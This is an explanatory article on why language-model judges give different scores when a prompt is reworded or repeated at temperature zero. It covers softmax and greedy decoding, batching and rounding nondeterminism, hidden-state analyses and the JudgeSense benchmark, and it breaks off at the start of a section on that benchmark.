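# Prompt wording sensitivity at temperature zero: how synonymous phrasings change the scores language models give

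## How a model turns a prompt into a score at temperature zero

Prompt wording sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to give a different output when someone rewords a request without intending to change its meaning. A language model is a program that takes text, called the prompt, and produces text to follow it. A slightly different reply does little harm in casual use, but it matters more when the reply is a number or verdict that somebody will use. Researchers and companies now commonly use models to grade other models' answers, estimate quantities and fill in surveys. A model that scores or compares texts is called a judge.

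Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, put the same items to judges under pairs of differently worded instructions. One pair reads:

- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The same statement follows in both cases. The judges' answers mostly matched, but not always. Most people would expect identical answers, especially at temperature zero, which has a reputation for making models deterministic. Temperature zero fixes how the model gets from its internal numbers to a word, but those numbers depend on the whole prompt, and a synonym is enough to change them.

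### From logits to a word

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes one raw value for every token in that vocabulary. This value is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

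p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each value positive and the division makes them add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits count: adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

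The program still has to choose one token, a step called decoding. It can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case "the" comes up about a third of the time. Temperature adjusts that draw by dividing every logit by a number τ before the softmax. With τ at 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and with τ at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. As τ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Division by zero is undefined, so at a temperature of zero the software skips the draw and outputs the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The program then adds the new token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next one.

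Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy decoding as deterministic, meaning that the same model given the same context will always produce the same string. This holds in principle, but on real hardware identical prompts sometimes produce different answers. Jurafsky and Martin add that hardly anyone uses greedy decoding for ordinary text, because the results are generic and repetitive. For scoring, however, people want dull, repeatable answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran twenty-four of their twenty-five judges at temperature zero, and the exception was a model that rejects any explicit temperature setting.

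### A written score is a choice among tokens

A model asked to rate an essay from 1 to 10 generates the score the same way it generates any other text. It assigns a logit to each possible next token, and greedy decoding selects the token with the highest one. This selection does not depend on how close the scores are to each other as numbers, such as 7 being closer to 8 than to 2.

Suppose someone asks a model for a rating in two synonymous wordings, A and B, and only three scores are at all likely.

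| Score | Logit, wording A | Probability, A | Logit, wording B | Probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.162 | 1.0 | 0.162 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.440 | 1.9 | 0.398 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.398 | 2.0 | 0.440 |

Wording B lowers the logit for 7 by 0.1 and raises the logit for 8 by 0.1, which changes each score's probability by about four percentage points. But at temperature zero, the model always outputs 7 under wording A and 8 under wording B.

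A different way of reading the same numbers gives a much calmer picture. Instead of keeping only the top token, one can average all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

probability-weighted score = Σ k × P(k),

where k runs over the permitted scores and their probabilities P(k) have been rescaled to add up to 1. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) credits this method to G-Eval, a scoring system from 2023, and notes that it requires access to the logits. For wording A the sum is 6 × 0.162 + 7 × 0.440 + 8 × 0.398, or about 7.24. For wording B it is about 7.28. The written score rose by a whole point while the weighted one rose by four hundredths.

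Whether the score changes depends on the margin, the gap in logits between the most probable token and the runner-up. Under wording A, the margin was 0.1. The runner-up overtakes the leader when its logit gains more than the margin on the leader's, and here it gained 0.2. If the logit for 7 had been 4.0 instead of 2.0, the same shift would have cut the margin from 2.1 to 1.9, and the model would have written 7 both times. The weighted score would still have risen, from 7.06 to 7.08. Temperature zero removes the randomness of sampling, but when the margin is small, it can turn a small shift in the logits into a full-point change in the score.

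Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the same condition for a different disturbance. They kept the prompt fixed and switched the 16-bit number format used for the model's arithmetic, which changes every logit by a rounding error. With TinyLlama, a small open model, 59 of 100 grade-school mathematics problems produced different text in the two formats. The median margin was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and about 5.9 in comparable cases where they agreed. They did not test rewording, so their results don't show how far a synonym moves the logits. But a shift flips the choice of token in the same way whatever causes it, so a rewording that moves the logits more than rounding does can overturn wider margins.

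Greedy output can also hide a change in the model's probabilities. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, imagine a model choosing between two brands of diaper, Pampers and Huggies, before and after Pampers cuts its price. If the probability of Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the choice flips and the model looks sensitive to price. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the choice stays with Huggies and the model looks insensitive, though the shift is twenty-four times as large. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that rewording a prompt had no effect. The number of permitted answers also affects whether a change is visible. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a shift from a confident YES to an uncertain one doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict, but the same shift on a five-point scale may change the score.

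Some evidence suggests that the discarded probabilities carry useful information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used four judge models to compare the weighted average with the top token, checking each against human preferences between pairs of responses. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because top-token scores often tie. When scoring responses one at a time on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both members of a pair the same top-token score 17% of the time, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so 35% of the time, even where the probabilities leaned one way. The experiment did not test whether the weighted average is steadier under rewording.

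### When the model reasons before it scores

In the case described so far, the model writes the score first. Many judges write an explanation before the score, so the score depends on every token of the explanation as well as on the prompt. Rewording the prompt can change any of those tokens. If it changes "clear but thin" to "thin but clear" in the second sentence, the model generates everything after that sentence, including the score, from a different text.

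Sun and Zhang use the term pivot token for the first token that settles the model's decision, and note that its position can vary with the text before it. The point of divergence may come much earlier. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a search for such points in GPT-3.5, now an old model. The experimenters started from a base text, which could be greedily decoded, and at each token had the model complete the text afresh from each alternative. They found single tokens at which the model's confidence in a final answer jumped from low to high. In the number-format experiments, Du and colleagues report that a single changed token typically makes the rest of the text diverge under greedy decoding. With Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, the final answers to 19% of the mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

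The probability-weighted score is also a weaker remedy when the model reasons before scoring. Wang and colleagues measured how widely each judge spread its probability over the possible scores, and in all the settings they report, the spread was narrower after an explanation. For GPT-4o scoring single responses, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which leaves the average close to the most probable score. So if two wordings lead to different explanations, the model may be confident in its score after each, and the weighted scores can then differ by nearly a whole point too. The uncertainty lies earlier, among the explanations the model might have written, and the probabilities at the final digit no longer reflect it.

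### Repeating, rewording and asking something else

An experimenter may get two different scores from one model after sending the same prompt twice, rewording it, or changing what it asks for. These cases are easy to confuse, but they need different explanations.

Sending the same prompt twice measures the noise of the whole system. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, call differences between these repeated runs randomness inconsistency. They call differences between two wordings paraphrase inconsistency, which they attribute to the paraphrase shifting the distribution of the logits. Any comparison of two wordings also includes the noise. Strictly speaking, wording sensitivity is only the change beyond what repetition alone produces, so a study that never repeats a prompt can't show how much of the difference it found is due to wording.

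A change in a prompt's substance is one that should change the output. Ahn and Yin gave models a question with several candidate answers and asked which were correct, then asked which were incorrect. In one case, GPT-4 had to find the greatest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000. It correctly chose option C, which is 9, but when asked for the incorrect options, it listed C again, along with D and E. This contradiction is a serious logical error for a model used as a judge, but it isn't an example of sensitivity to synonymous phrasing, because the two requests have different meanings.

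An earlier version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark, since withdrawn, counted some correct answers as inconsistent. One template (the fixed text of an instruction, into which each item goes) asked whether a response contained factual errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO, while the other wording called for YES. The benchmark therefore recorded a judge that answered both correctly as disagreeing with itself. The fault came to light because the rate of apparent flips was nearly identical for every judge, which suggested that the flips came from the questions rather than the models.

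Some synonyms seem to change a model's score much more than repeating the same prompt does. Ahn and Yin scored the mismatch between a model's lists of "correct" and "incorrect" answers from 0 to 100. For GPT-4, on questions about equations in scientific papers, five repeats of the original prompts averaged 42.8 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Asking for the "right" answers instead of the "correct" ones, with the reverse prompt reworded to match, gave 41.9, close to the variation between repeats. Asking for the "appropriate" ones gave 48.3, well outside that variation. On their two other sets of questions, neither rewording changed GPT-4's score by as much as 1.5 points.

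### What "synonymous" can guarantee

"Appropriate" may not have been a synonym for "correct", and even closer pairs of words can differ in meaning. The statement that light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second is correct for most purposes, but a physicist might hesitate to call it accurate, because the true figure is 299,792. A judge could therefore reasonably answer YES when asked whether the statement is correct and NO when asked whether it is accurate.

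Bellibatlu and colleagues run an automatic audit of their templates, which confirms that both wordings in a pair call for the same set of answers, that YES means the same thing in each, that both use the vocabulary of their own task, and that the two are not near-copies. The audit would catch the reversed question about factual errors. It cannot establish that two instructions call for the same judgement, and the researchers state that they assume this. "Factually correct" and "accurate" may imply slightly different standards. One phrase may also be more common than the other in the text on which a model was trained. The wordings also differ in layout. One template for comparing two passages places the search query almost halfway through, while another places it near the start.

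Readers can check the assumption that the paired instructions mean the same thing, because the benchmark's 880 items use only forty pairs, all of them published. The item is identical, letter for letter, under both wordings, so any difference in meaning must come from the instructions. No independent rater, human or model, has scored the pairs for equivalence. Until someone does, a score that changes when "accurate" replaces "correct" may reflect either an unstable model or a real difference between the two words.

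## Identical prompts: why repeated runs can differ at temperature zero

In principle, greedy decoding gives the same text for the same prompt every time, but companies that sell access to models warn customers not to count on it. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, stated in its documentation that even at a temperature of 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI gave a similar warning in 2024 and added a field to its replies that helps customers notice changes on OpenAI's side.

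### One prompt, a thousand times

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of identical prompts. The company's researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero with its reasoning mode off. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

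All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, which may be why the two continuations were nearly tied in probability. The 8 replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later.

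### How server traffic changes the logits

The differences start with rounding. Computing a logit takes an enormous number of additions. A computer stores fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for the sum of 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real formats keep more digits, but the order can still matter. Thinking Machines Lab added up eight numbers, whose true total was zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

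The operations that a model needs to generate text normally add their numbers in a fixed order, as long as the size of the job stays the same. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results matched to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation for why the order would change between two identical requests, which is that a GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also calls that explanation incomplete.

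To save time, a shared server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can work through whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software may split each sum across cores and combine the partial totals at the end. This groups the same numbers differently, which can change the last digits of the result. The number of requests alone can cause this change, and other users' text does not enter the reply. Since traffic varies from moment to moment and customers can't see it, the same prompt can get slightly different logits at different times.

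These differences matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested this in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* with 32,640 next-token predictions by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. They ran each text twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always gave the same top token. Batching changed it in 62 cases (0.19%), all where the margin between the top two tokens was below 0.05. Of the 1,405 predictions with margins that small, about 4% changed.

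How often predictions flip depends heavily on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three formats on one GPU and found no flips with 32-bit numbers, 45 with float16, and 320 with bfloat16. Both float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps fewer digits. In bfloat16, batching shifted the margin by 0.375 or more in roughly one prediction in a thousand. A shift that large could change the imaginary rating in the previous section, where 7 led 8 by a margin of 0.1, without any rewording.

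Longer replies are more likely to contain a flip. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, a one-token score would change about once in 500 requests, while a 1,000-token reply would change somewhere about 85% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because near-ties are not spread evenly. The predictions in the experiment came from Wikipedia text, and a model grading a borderline essay may have a near-tie at exactly the token that sets the score. Still, the estimate suggests that a judge that writes an explanation before its score is more exposed to this noise than one that writes only the score.

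### How often the answer changes

The 80 versions of Feynman's life don't show how often a score or a verdict would change, because two different texts can contain the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested this on models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. They gave each model eight sets of multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, with and without worked examples. For each of the resulting 80 combinations, they ran the identical prompts ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

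The table gives their results for GPT-4o with worked examples. An item counts as stable only if all ten runs agree, which is a stricter test than agreement between two runs.

| Questions | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Humorous name edits | 95.2% | 0% | 90.8% |
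| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% | 74.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 63.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% | 69.0% |

The answers varied much less than the texts, and least where the model was nearly always right. But on college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to only half of the 100 questions. It got 88% of them right in at least one run and 44% right in every run. For Mixtral, the figures were 75% and 3%. Accuracy over a whole question set varied less, presumably because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but on some sets the best and worst of ten runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart. Runs agreed less when replies were longer, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance to diverge.

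Some of this instability may come from the scoring. Atil and colleagues extracted the answers with hand-written rules, which they acknowledge limits how well their results generalize. They also used models on other companies' servers, where hardware or software changes they couldn't observe could have added to the differences between runs. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, the results were deterministic. On a commercial service, the same model had given the same answer in all ten runs to only 22% of the college mathematics questions. This fits the batching explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab worked out in detail a year later.

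### Removing the noise

The fix is to make the order of additions independent of the batch. A program is batch-invariant if it gives the same result for a request no matter how many others it processes at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up long lists of numbers to be batch-invariant. The hardest was attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software may split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 when it has four groups of cores to fill, and into a different number of parts when the load is different. The rewritten version uses pieces of 256 tokens whatever the load, which gives three full pieces and one of 232.

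With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimisation, so the remaining slowdown of about 60% could probably be reduced.

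Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty removed every flip in their experiment by calculating in 32-bit numbers, which took about twice the memory and computation. They also trained small models to have wider margins. On grade-school mathematics problems, this reduced token flips by 35% and cut the share of diverging replies from 53.8% to 38.1%. But accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and the remaining flips still occurred at margins as large as before.

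Laboratories can get perfect repeatability by accident. In one test with bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8, 16 and 32 had no effect on texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 still had no effect, but batches of 8 and 16 shifted the margin in about 54% of predictions. Someone who tested only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that batch size had no effect.

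### Which models still accept a temperature setting

For many of the newest models, customers can no longer set the temperature to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran every judge at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, and the restriction has since spread to most of the Claude range. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), any temperature other than the default produces an error on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can produce one on Haiku 5.5. The default was 1.0 in the 2025 documentation, so this rules out zero. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists the same error. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out for these models, its most capable. The guide's list of differences from Opus 5.5 doesn't mention the setting, so Opus 5.5 presumably has the same rule. The older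 Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* suggests that developers steer the model through the prompt instead. This is reasonable advice for tone or length, but prompting can't make a score repeatable, and relying on it makes results depend even more on wording.

In *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't run at temperature zero. The same instruction applies to token probabilities, so developers who leave reasoning on also can't calculate a probability-weighted score.

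Google's rules on setting temperature are less clear. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a third-party programming library, sets Gemini 3.1 Pro's temperature to 0.3 in an example. That suggests the model accepts the setting, but an outside developer's sample code is weak evidence of Google's rules, and it doesn't show whether later Gemini models accept the setting.

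Anyone who needs greedy decoding can still run an open model on their own hardware or use a hosted model that allows it. With hosted models that don't, two replies to the same prompt may differ because of sampling as well as rounding, so it takes more repeats to tell a wording effect from chance.

### Repeats as the baseline for rewording

An experiment on synonyms has to measure how much scores vary when an identical prompt is repeated, because only change beyond this noise counts as wording sensitivity. The noise depends on the model, the task and the server, so a figure from another study can't serve as the baseline. The experimenter has to repeat the identical prompts on the same service, preferably mixed in with the reworded ones, because repeats sent in quick succession may all run under the same server load and understate the noise.

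Repeating both wordings is prudent. A synonym can take up more tokens than the word it replaces, and repeated runs happen to agree at some text lengths, so one wording could be free of noise while the other is not. An experimenter who repeated only the noise-free wording would mistake the noise in the other for an effect of meaning or style.

A batch-invariant server would remove the need for most of these precautions, but it would not eliminate score differences between synonymous prompts. It fixes the order in which the model adds numbers, and changing a word changes the numbers being added.

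## Inside the model: how a synonym shifts the next-token probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation for why a synonym sometimes changes a model's scores enough to alter its answer. They argue that language models move the internal representations of synonymous prompts apart between the input and the logits, which leaves room for large differences in the output. Their mathematics helps explain what must happen for a synonym to change a probability, but their evidence that models separate synonymous prompts in this way is much weaker.

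### Hidden states

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's hidden state comes to reflect the whole prompt. The model calculates the logits for the next token from the last token's final hidden state.

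The hidden state at a given layer can be pictured as a point in space, with one coordinate for each of its numbers. Two wordings of a prompt give two points, and the distance between them measures how differently the model represents the wordings at that layer.

### A limit on the change

Liu and Chu follow the probability p of one possible next token, usually the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They work with its natural logarithm, log p. If rewording moves the hidden state by Δh, then for small moves

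Δ log p ≈ g · Δh = Σ gᵢ Δhᵢ.

Here g is the gradient, a list of how fast log p rises as each number in the hidden state increases. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the model as a straight line. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't be larger than the length of g times the length of Δh:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖.

The second factor is the distance between the two hidden states. If the distance and the gradient are both small, the rewording can barely change the token's probability.

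Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. One synonym moves the hidden state by (3, 4), a distance of 5. The change in log p is 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5, which multiplies the probability by about 12. Another synonym moves it by (4, −3), also a distance of 5, but the change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The bound is 2.5 in both cases because it is the largest change that a move of that length could cause, but the actual change depends on the direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a move in a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient and has very little effect.

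The bound is also approximate. A straight line approximates a curve well over short distances, but Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors in something as complex as a language model.

### Do models push synonymous prompts apart?

To measure these quantities, Liu and Chu used twelve templates from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They combined each template with 500 random questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and added 500 examples from Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. They tested eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are very small by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and neither it nor Pythia was trained to follow instructions.

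In Llama3.2-3B, on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the distance between synonymous prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose, as it did in every model and dataset. Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier that drew pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them.

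The distances for ResNet and the language models aren't directly comparable. Liu and Chu rescaled every list of numbers to length 1 before measuring distances in ResNet, so no distance could exceed 2. They can't have done this for the language models, where distances reached 70. Without rescaling, distances also depend on the lengths of the hidden states, which grow from layer to layer. If two hidden states each grow in length from 10 to 100 while the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also grows tenfold.

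Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, observed this pattern in three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the last hidden states of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The distances between neighbouring passages and the lengths of the hidden states both grew through the layers, but the average cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle, stayed roughly flat. The passages were unrelated rather than paraphrases, but the result shows that a growing distance does not necessarily mean a model is separating two texts in any meaningful sense.

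Liu and Chu's description implies that they compared the hidden states of the last token. If so, the difference between those states should also grow from near zero when two templates end in the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:". The states start out almost identical and can diverge only as the layers mix in the different words that came before.

A measure that ignores length gives a different result. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) took about 2,000 short sentences and a paraphrase of each, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They found each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals, then checked whether the matching paraphrases were also close neighbours. In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), agreement was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and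 clearly lower again only at the very last. Two smaller models gave broadly similar results. In a separate test based on cosine similarity, the right paraphrase was among a sentence's three closest matches 85% of the time at the best layer.

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) supports the same conclusion for instructions. It found that adding a question about emotion changed the hidden states of Llama3-8B-Instruct in largely the same way across three paraphrases of the question, except in the earliest layers. So the distance probably wouldn't keep growing if it were corrected for the size of the hidden states, at least through the middle of the model. Size affects Liu and Chu's bound less than it affects the distance, because gradients tend to shrink as hidden states grow. But the actual change in probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer is used to calculate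 the bound. A bound that rises from layer to layer therefore doesn't show that the change is growing, only that the limit on it is looser.

Similar internal states can still lead to different answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports Llama-3.2-3B's answers to five phrasings of a counting instruction when the correct count was 10. The original phrasing produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced 10. Just before a late layer that helps produce the answer, the leading number in the hidden state was 10 for both the original phrasing and a "how many" version, but the model then output 14 for the original and 10 for the "how many" version.

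### Which edits move the hidden state most

Liu and Chu also made seven kinds of edit to a prompt and measured how far each moved the hidden state. For a given original prompt, the gradient is fixed, so a larger distance means a higher bound.

| Edit | Example or method |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the first half | "helpful" becomes "useful" or "smart" |
| Synonym in the second half | "correct" becomes "suitable" |
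| Slight shift of tokens | "correct" goes and "now" appears a few words later |
| Large shift of tokens | The final instruction moves to the start |
| Typing errors | Keyboard slips in one to three words |
| Formatting errors | One to three stray spaces, capitals or punctuation marks |
| Paraphrase | GPT-5.4 replaces one to three words |

Typing errors usually moved the hidden state more than formatting errors did, and paraphrases moved it least. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typo breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Moving the instruction to the start always had a larger effect than shifting it slightly.

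The effect of swapping a single synonym depended on the word's position, but not in the same way across models. In Pythia, a swap in the second half always moved the hidden state further than one in the first half. The two smaller Qwen1.5 models showed the same pattern, but in the 4-billion-parameter version the first half mattered more. GPT-2 showed no steady trend with size. It is also unclear whether swapping a synonym has more effect than shifting tokens. Liu and Chu report in their main text that shifts move the hidden state further, but in their appendix they report the opposite for every model and dataset.

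Some of the swaps, such as "smart" for "helpful" or "suitable" for "correct", are not really synonyms.

### From a higher bound to a different answer

To connect the bound with behaviour, Liu and Chu compared it with PromptSensiScore, a measure that Zhuo and colleagues introduced. For one question, it takes every pair of templates and averages the absolute difference in the model's performance:

S = Σ |Y(i) − Y(j)| / number of pairs,

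where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. Twelve templates make 66 pairs. If a model gets a question wrong under one template only, 11 pairs disagree and S is 0.17. If it fails under three, 27 pairs disagree and S is 0.41. The maximum for twelve templates is 36 out of 66, or about 0.55, when the model is right exactly half the time.

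A model that is always wrong counts as perfectly steady under this score, even if it gives a different wrong answer each time, so weaker models can look better. On a set of programming problems, Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 80% accuracy with a score of 0.15, while Llama3-70B averaged 71% with a score of 0.07. Llama tended to fail hard problems under every template, whereas GPT-4o often solved them under some.

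Liu and Chu found that, within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore. This supports their theory only modestly, because each family had just two or three models and a third factor, such as accuracy, could affect both measures. Another of their results counts against using the bound as a predictor. When they tracked the probability of a random digit instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher, but the log probability actually changed much less.

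A large change in an option's log probability changes the answer only if it changes which option is most likely. Suppose a template ending in "Answer:" gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.20. Another template stops after the last option, so the model is likely to start with something other than a letter, and the probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.017. The log probability of A has dropped by about 2.5, but A is still about three times as likely as B. A program that compares only the letters would record A as the answer both times.

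The twelve templates differ in this way. Some end with "Answer:", some stop after the last option, and three end by asking for a reply of A, B, C or D. Liu and Chu found changes of similar size for right and wrong letters, as one would expect if the letters' logits often rise and fall together. The same problem affects their finding that in nine of the eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did, because a template that raised every logit equally would add to that variation without changing any probability.

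There is some independent evidence that instructions strongly affect the output. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, calculated gradients for individual tokens in four older models and found that tokens in the instruction affected the output more, on average, than tokens in the item. Zhuo and colleagues provide better evidence on margins. They tested three models on common-sense questions and found that the answers that stayed the same across templates were also the ones to which the models gave the highest probability.

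### Replacing one hidden state with another

Liu and Chu's most direct test was activation steering. They ran a model on one wording, replaced the hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from a second wording, and let the model finish. This forces the distance between the two hidden states at that layer to zero. They compared the resulting log probability with the one the second wording produced without the intervention.

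For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average difference without steering was 2.49, a factor of 12 in probability. Steering reduced it to 1.66 when applied a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three quarters, which is still a factor of about 2. Steering reduced the difference in all eleven models and on all four multiple-choice datasets, and always reduced it more at later layers.

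This shows that the hidden state carries much of the wording's effect, but not that distance is responsible, because overwriting the hidden state removes every difference, including direction. A better test of distance would move the hidden state equally far in a random direction and check whether the probability changed as much. Some reduction was also almost guaranteed, since the steered model finishes its calculation from the second wording's hidden-state values.

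The bound allows no change when the distance is zero, yet a sizeable difference remained. This is probably because Liu and Chu replaced only the last token's hidden state, so later layers could still get information about the first wording from the earlier tokens. If so, the bound leaves out one way a synonym affects the answer.

### Models that write several tokens at once

The models discussed so far write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in an order it determines as it goes. To save time, it can fill several blanks in one step, but it then picks each of those tokens without taking the others into account.

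In *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how diffusion language models react to tiny changes in a prompt. They wrote eight nearly identical templates for grade-school mathematics problems, with differences such as an added "please" or a stray quotation mark. Repeated runs of the same template gave identical results in their set-up, so noise between runs can't explain the differences in accuracy between templates. The table shows how accuracy varied across the eight templates for the diffusion model LLaDA-8B and for Qwen3-8B, which generates text from left to right.

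| Model and method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, left to right | 91.7% | 0.9 points |
| LLaDA, one token per step | 77.6% | 1.1 points |
| LLaDA, every token above 90% confidence | 77.6% | 1.4 points |
| LLaDA, two tokens per step | 74.3% | 3.2 points |
| LLaDA, four tokens per step | 66.0% | 3.8 points |

Filling in several tokens at a fixed rate made LLaDA about three times as sensitive to these edits. In one example, adding two asterisks and dropping a full stop changed the model's answer to a file-download problem from 120 minutes to 160. The second answer is correct, but the model reached it through faulty arithmetic.

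The gap between Qwen3-8B and LLaDA's one-token method is too small to show that diffusion models are more sensitive in general. Qwen3-8B is also much more accurate, so it probably has fewer borderline answers. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLaDA's one-token method with the same template on a different type of GPU, rounding differences shifted accuracy by up to 0.8 points, almost as much as a stray character did.

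Heavier rewording had a much larger effect. Across eight templates that set the same task in different styles, accuracy under the one-token method ranged from 68.2% to 78.5%. The worst template began "Hey, can you help me solve this math problem?" and the best began "Solve the math problem below." Replies were limited to 128 tokens, so the chatty version may have done worse partly because it led to longer explanations that were cut off.

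## One rating requested in two wordings: the JudgeSense benchmark

In the JudgeSense benchmark, Bellibatlu and colleagues compare how much a judge's answers vary when the prompt is reworded with how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated. Each judge answers every item four times, twice with each of two wordings.

### The items, judges and wordings

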